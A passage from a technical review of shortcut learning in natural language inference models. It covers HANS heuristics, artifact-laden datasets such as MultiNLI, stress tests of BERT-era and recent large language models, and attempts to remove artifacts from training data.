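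| Heuristic | Accepts any hypothesis that … | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

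Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. Training on MultiNLI encourages a model to learn all three. The training data has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the heuristic is right 89% of the time. For the subsequence and constituent heuristics, the figure is about 95%. The exceptions may not teach a model much, because in 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation.

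HANS has ten templates for each heuristic, five for entailed pairs and five for non-entailed ones, with 1,000 examples per template. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any arrangement, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being absurd. For templates that depend on a verb taking a certain construction, they used only verbs that appear in that construction at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data. They also merged contradiction and neutral into a single label, "non-entailment", because the two are hard to separate here. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge.

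They tested four models trained on MultiNLI: DAM, ESIM, BERT and SPINN, which combines words according to a grammatical parse of the sentence.

| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
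| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models almost always answered "entailment", so they did worse on the non-entailed pairs than random guessing, which would have got half of them right. SPINN, the least accurate model on MultiNLI, did best on the non-entailed subsequence pairs, probably because "the actor danced" is not a unit in its parse of "The doctor near the actor danced".

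BERT's accuracy varied widely between templates. It rejected half of the hypotheses taken from inside a clause with "if" or "unless", but none of those taken from the sentence's other clause. It scored 0% on subject–object swaps. Goldberg had already found that this version of BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, so McCoy and colleagues conclude that it probably had the grammatical information but hadn't learned from MultiNLI that inference depends on it.

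That 0% needs some caution. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, trained a BERT of the same size on MultiNLI and reached the same 84% there, but got 73% on the swaps. One trained copy's result evidently doesn't reliably predict another's, even when their MultiNLI scores match.

### What can each kind of test show?

Adding a phrase such as "and true is true" doesn't change the correct label, so a researcher can add it to thousands of natural pairs without relabelling them. If the model's answer changes, something irrelevant has influenced it, but accuracy alone doesn't show what. As McCoy and colleagues note, Naik and colleagues' word overlap test lowers the overlap between the sentences, so a fall in accuracy could come from a model that relies on overlap or from one that is confused by the strange ending. Chien and Kalita found that all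 the models they ran on these tests had the same relative strengths and weaknesses, and judged the tests too poorly targeted to reveal much. HANS separated the same models far more clearly. Passing a distraction test also proves little, since a model that ignores the premise would pass the length test.

An edit that changes the label, such as a subject–object swap, exposes a model that misses the change. But all the edited pairs have the same intended label, so a model that has seen a few can give that label to every near copy. When Nie and colleagues added 20,000 swaps to each round of ESIM's training, its accuracy on new swaps rose from 2.1% to 99.1%, but its accuracy on moved adjectives was still only 6.5%. They take this as a failure to generalise, which is fair as far as the correct label goes. However, ESIM did come to rely somewhat less on overlap. Its "entailment" answers to the moved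 adjectives fell from 86% to 67%, while its "contradiction" answers, which were also wrong, rose from 10% to 27%.

HANS avoids this problem by including examples of both labels at the same level of overlap. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, and the half it gets wrong can be predicted from the heuristics. General difficulty with the sentences would give no reason to expect errors in that half rather than the other.

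The price is that the two halves have to differ in something besides overlap. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain why there is no way around this. They describe a feature of a text by two probabilities:

- The **probability of necessity** is the chance that an example would lose its label if something else took the feature's place.
- The **probability of sufficiency** is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

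A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a researcher can change the name and expect the same answer. Word overlap is often necessary for entailment but not sufficient, so a good model should react when it changes. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The teacher paid the doctor". To test whether a model treats overlap as sufficient, a researcher has to keep the overlap constant and change the label another way, such as with a passive verb or the word "probably". The model may then fail because it doesn't understand passives, even if it doesn't treat overlap as sufficient.

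Joshi, Pan and He compared HANS with MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. On pairs that are not entailed, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on MultiNLI, and the smaller BERT-base scored 12.9% and 82.5%. A model's error rate on HANS is therefore a poor guide to how often it goes wrong on ordinary text. The MultiNLI scores probably overstate the models' ability, though, because up to a fifth of the words in those hypotheses are new and one of them could give away the label, whereas HANS hypotheses contain no new content words.

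### Is it fair to test models on sentences like these?

Some stress tests use sentences that people rarely write, such as ones ending in "and false is not true" or "The senators near the lawyer danced". A model trained without such sentences might fail on them because they are strange, whatever rule it follows on normal ones.

The usual reply, that people also manage these sentences easily without practice, is true of the swapped captions but only partly true of HANS. Three linguists who didn't know the project averaged 97% on HANS. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. McCoy and colleagues had already excluded 105 of the 200 participants for missing at least one very easy control question. Some of the templates produce sentences known to mislead human readers, such as "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", where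 "the professors" at first looks like the object of "presented".

Accuracy on each half of the test is more informative than the average. The workers got 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the others right, so sharing words with the premise didn't bias them towards "entailment". DAM and ESIM got at least 97% of the entailed pairs right, but at most 3% of the others. The strangeness of the test pairs might explain why a model falls back on a default answer, but not why that answer is "entailment".

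Liu, Schwartz and Smith tested the objection by continuing to train models on a few examples from each stress test. If accuracy on the stress test recovers and the MultiNLI score holds, the original training data probably lacked something the model could learn. If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If the MultiNLI score falls, the stress test and MultiNLI conflict, perhaps because one has artifacts that the other lacks.

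All three outcomes occurred. On the word overlap and negation tests, 100 examples closed more than 90% of ESIM's gap without hurting its performance on MultiNLI. Neither ESIM nor DAM recovered much on spelling or length, and a version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter didn't help with spelling. Both models closed the gap on the number test, ESIM with 100 examples and DAM with 750, but became substantially worse on MultiNLI, presumably because they had learned the test's shortcuts about "more than" and "less than".

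So the objection that the models failed for lack of examples is largely right for the two tautologies. But the added phrase is always the same and always comes last, so a model could recover by learning to ignore it, and still treat "not" as a sign of contradiction everywhere else.

McCoy and colleagues ran a similar check with many more examples, adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI's training set. ESIM and BERT then scored about 100% on HANS. DAM still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, as expected of a model that ignores word order. To test whether ESIM and BERT had merely memorised the templates, the researchers left some templates out of the training data. BERT learned to reject hypotheses about a relative clause, scoring 93% on a template left out of its training. But when its extra training included passive sentences only in non-entailed pairs, it also rejected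 every entailed passive, though it had accepted nearly all of them before.

The extra training also helped on the same-word pairs of the Comparisons dataset, which use different vocabulary from HANS and a construction that HANS doesn't contain. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% when the noun phrases were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long.

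## Do pretrained encoders and large language models still fail?

By 2019, pretrained models had learned most of the word relations in BreakingNLI, but they still labeled many of the false hypotheses in HANS as entailed. Larger and newer language models do much better on HANS, and they can label new sentence pairs that contain none of the best-known cues. Their scores on MultiNLI still don't show how they reach their answers, because they keep much of that accuracy when researchers delete words that a reader would need.

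### BERT in 2019: good with words, poor with structure

ESIM starts with pretrained vectors for single words, but BERT's whole network is pretrained, mainly by predicting hidden words. In 2019, Chien and Kalita trained two sizes each of BERT and MT-DNN on MultiNLI. MT-DNN is a version of BERT with extra training on nine language tasks. The last three columns of the table cover the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it.

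| Model | MultiNLI | BreakingNLI | HANS, not entailed: overlap | HANS, not entailed: subsequence | HANS, not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 76.8% | 65.6% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| BERT base | 84.2% | 92.2% | 54.7% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| BERT large | 85.8% | 94.2% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 44.7% |
| MT-DNN base | 84.2% | 92.9% | 73.0% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| MT-DNN large | 86.7% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 31.2% | 22.9% |

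Glockner and colleagues trained ESIM on SNLI and reported its BreakingNLI score. On that test, BERT large matches the 94.1% they estimated for people. But BERT base correctly labels fewer than one in ten of the non-entailed pairs for two of the three HANS heuristics.

Its 54.7% on the third heuristic is unstable, because copies of BERT with similar MultiNLI scores can differ widely on HANS. McCoy and colleagues got 16%, and *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports 9.5%, with a margin of almost ten points.

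The BreakingNLI scores also need checking, because always answering "contradiction" gets 87.4% accuracy. *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* reports results by label for models trained on SNLI.

| Model | Entailments recognised | Contradictions recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0% | 93.0% | 95.5% |
| KIM | 97.3% | 79.0% | 88.2% |
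| GPT | 84.9% | 72.6% | 78.8% |
| ESIM with ELMo | 98.2% | 48.8% | 73.5% |
| ESIM | 99.4% | 46.6% | 73.0% |

BERT recognises nearly all the pairs of both kinds, about 93% overall, so it isn't just favouring the common label. Pretraining didn't always help this much. OpenAI's first GPT model did worse than KIM, which gets its word relations from WordNet, and adding ELMo's pretrained, context-dependent word vectors to ESIM made hardly any difference.

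BERT had also learned that some word relations work in only one direction. A man holding a saxophone is holding an instrument, but a man holding an instrument may not be holding a saxophone. The researchers found only 32 such one-way entailments in BreakingNLI, since the rest are paraphrases. When they swapped premise and hypothesis, BERT's accuracy on these pairs fell by 97 points, as it should when the entailment no longer holds. ESIM's fell by only 25, so it mostly kept predicting "entailment".

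BERT and KIM made different mistakes. BERT correctly labelled a sun-lit neighbourhood as contradicting a moon-lit one, a pair of words missing from WordNet. KIM, but not BERT, was right on an example in which two people were "inside" in the premise and "outside" in the hypothesis. On the antonym test by Naik and colleagues, BERT scored 56.1% and KIM 49.1%, but at least one of them was right on 65.2% of the pairs.

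### Why word knowledge may come before structure

Predicting hidden words is good training for recognizing the relations in BreakingNLI. In "They flew from Peru to ___", the missing word is probably a country but almost certainly not Peru. To fill such gaps well, a network has to represent both what countries have in common and that they are different places, whereas GloVe vectors capture mainly the similarity.

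Pretraining also teaches grammar, since a model must find the subject to choose between "is" and "are". Like McCoy and colleagues, Chien and Kalita think that MultiNLI doesn't teach models to use this grammar for inference. They think this explains failures such as BERT's almost complete inability to handle "or", a word that must have appeared very often in its pretraining data. Given "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author", both sizes of BERT nearly always inferred that the actor had helped the lawyers.

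Another experiment by Chien and Kalita supports this view. They gave BERT large the same sentences with brackets marking the grammatical structure, and trained it on MultiNLI again. It improved on some sentences, including those with a relative clause after the subject, but most scores that had been close to zero stayed there, so the model still wasn't using the structure in those cases.

Model size also matters. BERT large (24 layers) and BERT base (12 layers) were trained on the same text, but the larger model scored 22 to 40 points higher on the non-entailed parts of HANS and only two points higher on BreakingNLI. Chien and Kalita infer that a model needs fewer layers to handle word meaning than sentence structure. That may be right, but BERT base already scored 92% on BreakingNLI, which left little room for improvement.

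Longer training on MultiNLI may make the problem worse. Between the second and third pass through the data, MT-DNN large lost only 0.1 points on MultiNLI, but its accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs fell from 47.4% to 42.5%. It got worse on pairs with passives and relative clauses, and better on pairs with words such as "hopefully" and "maybe". This was a single training run, and HANS scores can vary a lot, as the differences between copies of BERT base show.

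### Large language models on HANS

Large language models learn to predict the next word, and they train on far more text than BERT did. They can label a sentence pair from a written prompt, without further training on an NLI dataset. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them on pairs from MultiNLI and HANS.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, not entailed: overlap | HANS, not entailed: subsequence | HANS, not entailed: constituent |
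|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-4 was about as accurate as BERT large on MultiNLI but far better on HANS. It also labeled at least 95% of the entailed pairs correctly, so it wasn't labeling every pair as non-entailment. Llama 2 13B behaved much like the models of 2019 on two of the heuristics HANS tests.

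Yuan and colleagues conclude that asking a model to reason step by step notably reduces its use of shortcuts, but accuracy on non-entailed pairs alone isn't enough to establish that. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 2 13B's accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs rose from 6.0% to 56.8%, but its accuracy on entailed ones fell from 99.7% to 52.5%. The average hardly changed, from 53% to 55%. The model no longer answered "entailment" almost every time, but it was still barely better than chance at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

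Examples in the prompt could strengthen the bias. When Yuan and colleagues added three labelled MultiNLI pairs to the prompt, Llama 2 70B classified nearly every HANS pair as entailment, and its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs fell below 4% for all three heuristics.

The researchers also added a true statement, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each MultiNLI hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 85.6% to 54.3%. Negation may be only part of the reason, because accuracy also fell to 67.4% when they inserted phrases like "and red is red" five times. The two tests also differ in the number and position of the added phrases, so the difference between the two drops doesn't isolate the effect of "not".

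By November 2026, much smaller models could pass most of HANS. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested seven open models with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters that return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The two with fewer than a billion parameters scored 81% or more on the overlap and subsequence pairs, but only 16% to 21% on the non-entailed constituent pairs. The five larger models avoided this failure. The percentages are rough because Delaunay used only 300 HANS pairs, of which 86 were non-entailed constituent pairs.

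Laya-421M, one of the two models that failed, scored 96.0% on 300 SNLI pairs, the highest of all seven models. People score an estimated 87.7% on SNLI's test set, so Laya-421M's developers may have trained it on SNLI. Either way, a model can score highest on SNLI and still wrongly conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

### Replacing the same word in both sentences

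Published scores of large language models on BreakingNLI are hard to find, but *MERGE*, from October 2025, is a similar test. Unlike in BreakingNLI, a program replaces the word in both sentences, such as "girl" with "boy", so the label stays the same. A model doesn't need to know how girls and boys differ and only has to give the new pair the same label it gave the old one.

The replacements come from models like BERT, and a program accepts a new word only if that word is at least as probable in context as the original. The new pairs keep the usual cues, unlike those in most stress tests. A hypothesis-only classifier still labels 57% of the SNLI variants correctly, compared with 33% for guessing.

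The test covered many fine-tuned models and two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They were about as accurate on individual variants as on the original pairs. The researchers then counted an original pair as correct only if a model got a certain share of its variants right. Most models matched their original accuracy only when that share was about half or lower.

*MERGE* calls this poor generalisation, which is true by its strict standard but easy to misread. For the original pairs that the models labelled correctly, they also labelled 97% of the variants correctly. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each variant would get 20 out of 20 right only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). The results therefore show that models make occasional errors after harmless changes, not that such changes usually cause errors. The two language models are also small and date from 2024.

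### Errors on pairs that divide people

Some of the remaining errors on the original datasets are weak evidence about a model's ability to do inference, because people disagree about the answers. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, got wrong, and found all of them at least somewhat ambiguous. In one, the premise says that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis says that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The dataset's label is contradiction, and 69 of 100 people agreed. The model answered "neutral", as did the other 31.

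Llama 3.1 405B was also tested on about 1,500 selected SNLI pairs with 100 human labels each, which are much harder than the dataset as a whole. The majority label among the 100 differs from SNLI's own label for a quarter of the pairs. The model agreed with SNLI's label on 64.6% of the pairs and with the majority label on 67.3%.

### Deleting nouns from both sentences

Another approach is to remove information and measure how much accuracy remains. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted whole classes of words from both sentences in each pair and tested eight language models, along with encoders such as RoBERTa. Without its nouns, "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a", and "The pets are sitting on a couch" becomes "The are sitting on a".

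To compare models with different starting scores, they calculate how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c),

where s_clean is the accuracy on the original pairs, s_pert is the accuracy on the altered ones, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. RoBERTa scores 87.8% on MultiNLI and 72.8% without nouns. With three labels, c is 33.3%, so

R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 72.

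RoBERTa therefore keeps 72% of its advantage. The table compares MultiNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to make models fail.

| System | Accuracy on MultiNLI | R without nouns, MultiNLI | R without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 26% |
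| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 43% | 38% |

All systems that answer directly keep 36% to 72% of their advantage on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Shuffling the words gives a similar contrast. The four open models (the two OLMo models, Qwen and Muse Glimmer) keep 32% to 52% on MultiNLI and at most 18% on average on ANLI.

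Most of these figures are corrected for a model's constant preference for one answer. When nouns are removed, some models give almost every pair the same answer. Muse Glimmer does so for 96% of the MultiNLI pairs. Where a model's answer probabilities were available, the researchers averaged its score for each answer across all pairs, subtracted that average, and picked the answer with the highest remaining score. This correction doesn't use the correct labels. DeepSeek keeps 49% of its advantage on MultiNLI with the correction and only 22% without it. The correction wasn't possible for Mistral or Grok.

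A model that stays accurate after words are deleted isn't always using shortcuts. In the example about the dogs, "running" and "sitting" remain, and a person could reasonably infer a contradiction from what is left. Subject matter may also partly explain the contrast with ANLI. Deleting numbers removes at most 4% of the four open models' advantage on MultiNLI but 29% to 35% on ANLI. Numbers aren't among MultiNLI's known cues, so ANLI evidently depends more on exact details, many of which are carried by nouns such as names.

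### Have the models memorised MultiNLI?

MultiNLI has been online for years, so a language model may have seen its pairs in pretraining and recognise them even with words missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways.

Qwen guessed a hidden word in each pair about as well on ANLI as on MultiNLI. The probabilities that the models assigned to the rarest words in each pair gave no sign that MultiNLI was especially familiar. Public pretraining data was also searched for 13-word sequences from the datasets, using the data for OLMo 2 because an index for OLMo 3 wasn't yet available. There were matches for 72% of the premises in the first part of ANLI, many of which come from Wikipedia, but for only 21% of MultiNLI's. No more than 4% of the long hypotheses in either dataset had a match.

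If memorisation explained the results, deleting words should reduce accuracy less on pairs whose premise appears in the pretraining data. Of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and deletions, seven showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance. The average difference was less than one point. This is good evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule it out for every model, because the search for premises misses paraphrased copies and the developers of most of the models haven't published their training data.

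Madaan and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2024 on five datasets, including SNLI. They trained two models themselves, so they could search all of the training data. Removing the test pairs that shared text with it made virtually no difference to the scores. For SNLI and MultiNLI, the evidence comes mainly from the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, because the smaller one never did better than chance on either dataset, so memorisation couldn't have been raising its scores.

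If the models haven't memorised the pairs, cues in the hypotheses may explain why they still do well without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a hypothesis-only classifier to split the MultiNLI pairs into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones without nouns, and 18.1 points less without the premise. The second result is the clearer sign of cues, because without a premise there is nothing to infer from.

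The evidence from MultiNLI is mixed, however. When the nouns were missing, Qwen and both OLMo models lost less on easy pairs than on hard ones, but GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy pairs. Hypothesis cues also cannot fully explain the contrast with ANLI. If they did, models should keep more of their advantage on MultiNLI than on ANLI when the premise is missing, but three of the six models with corrected scores kept less. Those three may already know some of ANLI's answers, since many of its premises are about subjects covered in Wikipedia.

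### New pairs, with and without the usual cues

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which weren't among the models tested, wrote most of the hypotheses. For 168 pairs they followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and for 148 they had to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pair a sentence from an earlier version of an article with one from a later version. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where every volunteer agreed with the intended label.

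A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI labels 65.5% of the MultiNLI-style pairs correctly, but only 41.9% of the cue-free pairs. Negation words appear in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free contradictions.

| Model | Accuracy: MultiNLI-style | Accuracy: cue-free | R without nouns: MultiNLI-style | R without nouns: cue-free | R with only nouns and verbs: MultiNLI-style | R with only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
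|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 97.3% | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2% | 94.6% | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8% | 98.0% | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 94.6% | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% | 96.6% | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% | 93.2% | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
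| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 98.2% | 93.9% | 50% | 42% | – | – |

The models label 93% to 98% of the cue-free pairs correctly when all the words are in place. The classifier's score of 41.9% suggests that a few cues may remain, but these couldn't account for scores as high as the models'. So the models can draw the inference without the usual shortcuts, at least on pairs clear enough for the volunteers to agree with the intended label.

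With nouns removed, all eight models keep more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style pairs. The models can't have memorised these pairs, so something about the style must make the pairs easier to label from incomplete sentences. The order reverses in the last two columns, where the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, removing adjectives, adverbs and function words such as "the", "no" and "of". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the models had been using cues in the function words.

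The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting a negation also changes what a sentence means. If the premise says that a council approved a plan and the hypothesis says that it did not approve the plan, deleting "not" makes the hypothesis seem to follow from the premise. A careful reader who used no shortcuts would make the same error, and more often on the MultiNLI-style pairs, because many of their contradictions contain a negation.

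Adverbs seem especially important on MultiNLI itself. The standard scheme for tagging words counts "not" and "never" as adverbs. When the researchers kept adverbs as well as nouns and verbs, the four open models retained 49% to 59% of their advantage, compared with 30% to 38% without adverbs. On ANLI, adverbs added at most five points. The models therefore probably rely heavily on negation on MultiNLI, but these deletions can't show whether they understand "not" or just take it as a sign of contradiction.

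The new pairs have other limits. Most have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. All eight models saw the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be.

### Does reasoning make a difference?

Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasons before answering, seems to be an exception on the older datasets. It keeps 43% of its advantage on MultiNLI without nouns and 38% on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because they tested it on only 400 pairs per task. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 43% is more than ten points either way.

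Grok also looks less exceptional next to Mistral Large 3, the other model whose scores aren't corrected for answer bias. Mistral keeps 36% on MultiNLI and 23% on ANLI. On the new pairs, Grok follows the same pattern as the other models. When nouns are removed, it loses 22.7 points less on the MultiNLI-style pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier gets right than on the others. Testing more reasoning models would show whether reasoning reduces the gap between MultiNLI and ANLI.

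### Word overlap and negation inside newer models

Some recent studies look for the old weaknesses in a model's internal vectors. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a sentence with most of the same words as the original but a different meaning. A good representation should place the original closer to the paraphrase than to the third sentence.

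Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often placed a sentence closer to a misleading one that shared its words than to one that shared its meaning, even in their later layers. Models trained specifically to represent sentence meaning did almost perfectly when the misleading sentence changed a name, but struggled when it changed only a property or a relation, such as who does what to whom. InferSent had similar trouble with comparisons in 2018. But these tests measure distances between vectors, and a language model given both sentences together might still label the pair correctly.

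Models trained on SNLI tended to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, but some newer models often answer as if it weren't there. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. The models preferred the right one only 45% to 58% of the time, when chance would be 50%. Without the negation, they were right at least 92% of the time.

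Adding the negation shifted the models' preference towards the right answer in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the later layers, which raise the probability of words associated with the negated one, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When they stopped those layers from using information from most of the earlier words, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%. They tested older models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sentence completion, so these results don't show how current models label NLI pairs that contain a negation.

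## Can the artifacts be removed from the data, or their influence from training?

Researchers have found several ways to weaken the artifacts in NLI data, but the resulting datasets have rarely produced better models. Changing the training method has helped more, raising scores on HANS but lowering them somewhat on the original benchmarks. Most of this work dates from 2019 and 2020.

### Deleting the easy pairs

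In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues saw two problems with removing the artifacts by deleting every pair that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right and training on the rest.

Deletion can reverse a clue, as in the earlier example of "no". Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, counted words in a sample of 8,500 MultiNLI pairs. "No" occurs 461 times in the hypotheses, 407 of them in contradictions. Deleting those contradictions would leave 54 occurrences, all in pairs with other labels, so "no" would become evidence against contradiction.

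The other problem is that easy pairs often contain real inferences. The word "animal" is a clue to entailment, but a dog is an animal, and a model trained without such pairs may not learn this.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, measured how much removing biased examples from the training data harms a model. They trained three deliberately limited classifiers on SNLI, deleted the training pairs that each one labelled correctly, and trained ordinary models on the remainder. The first classifier saw only the hypothesis, the second used handmade features such as word overlap and negation, and the third was a bag-of-words model that read both sentences.

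| Pairs deleted from training | BERT | ESIM | DAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Those solved from the hypothesis alone | 71.2% | 70.3% | 67.0% |
| Those solved from handmade features | 46.3% | 38.1% | 37.2% |
| Those solved by the bag-of-words model | 35.8% | 22.2% | 27.1% |

These are scores on the ordinary SNLI test. A model that had learned nothing would still get about a third of the pairs right. ESIM and DAM did worse, which the smaller training set can't explain, so they must have learned to associate some clues with the wrong labels.

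A BERT model trained on all of MultiNLI labeled almost every pair in the HANS stress test as entailment. When He and colleagues deleted the training pairs that could be solved with handcrafted features and trained BERT on the rest, it labeled almost none of the HANS pairs as entailment, which is no more useful.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across the labels instead of eliminating them. If the 54 cases of "no" outside contradictions were split evenly between entailed and neutral pairs, balancing the word would mean keeping 27 of its 407 cases in contradictions. This is easy for one word, but a hypothesis contains several, so deleting a pair to balance "no" also changes the counts for the other words in that hypothesis.

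Deletion works when researchers know exactly which pairs to delete. In an experiment by He and colleagues, each SNLI hypothesis began with an added word naming a label. The word named the correct label in a chosen share of the training pairs and a random label in the rest. Deleting only the pairs with a planted correct label made the word uninformative, and models trained on the remaining pairs beat those trained on all of them. In the original data, researchers don't know which workers wrote "sleeping" out of habit, so they can't tell exactly which pairs to delete.

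### Changing what workers do

Another option is to collect better data from the start. Bowman and colleagues compared MultiNLI's method with four alternatives, using 19 professional annotators and premises from Wikipedia. They collected 8,500 training pairs with each method and trained RoBERTa on each set. The last column of the table gives RoBERTa's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, after further training on each task.

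| What the annotators did | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Accuracy with both sentences | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote hypotheses from scratch, as for MultiNLI | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 |
| The same, with a whole paragraph as the premise | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 |
| Edited copies of the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 |
| Edited a different but similar sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 |

Having annotators edit a copy of the premise weakened the clues to the label the most. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell by 17.5 points, while accuracy with both sentences fell by only two, so noisier labels can't be the main reason for the drop. When annotators wrote from scratch, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions, whereas the strongest clue in the edited copies, "years", was in a neutral hypothesis in only 135 of 239 uses. Word overlap with the premise showed no clear relation to the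 label, although editing copies might have been expected to make it a new clue.

In the fourth alternative, annotators had to write a sentence that was true of one premise but not of a similar one, and another that was false only of the first. This method produced no neutral pairs, so its hypothesis-only score of 56.9% isn't comparable with those in the table. A two-label version of MultiNLI of the same size scored 62.4%.

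All four alternatives were worse than writing from scratch as preparation for the SuperGLUE tasks, though still better than no NLI training, which gave an average of 67.3. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the artifacts are "a tolerable side-effect" of the creativity that an empty text box encourages. That judgement concerns the data's value for other tasks, and a dataset can be good preparation for question answering while still teaching a model to treat "never" as a sign of contradiction. But the three alternatives in the table also scored lower on an NLI test written by experts, at 32 to 36 compared with 40.5 for writing from scratch (0 is chance and 100 is perfect). Weaker clues evidently didn't make the models better at inference, at least with 8,500 training pairs.

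In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) had workers label sentence pairs instead of writing sentences. A program paired similar sentences from news articles or Wikipedia, or paired an English sentence with a machine translation of its foreign-language counterpart. Labelling is quicker than writing, so the same budget bought about twice as many pairs.

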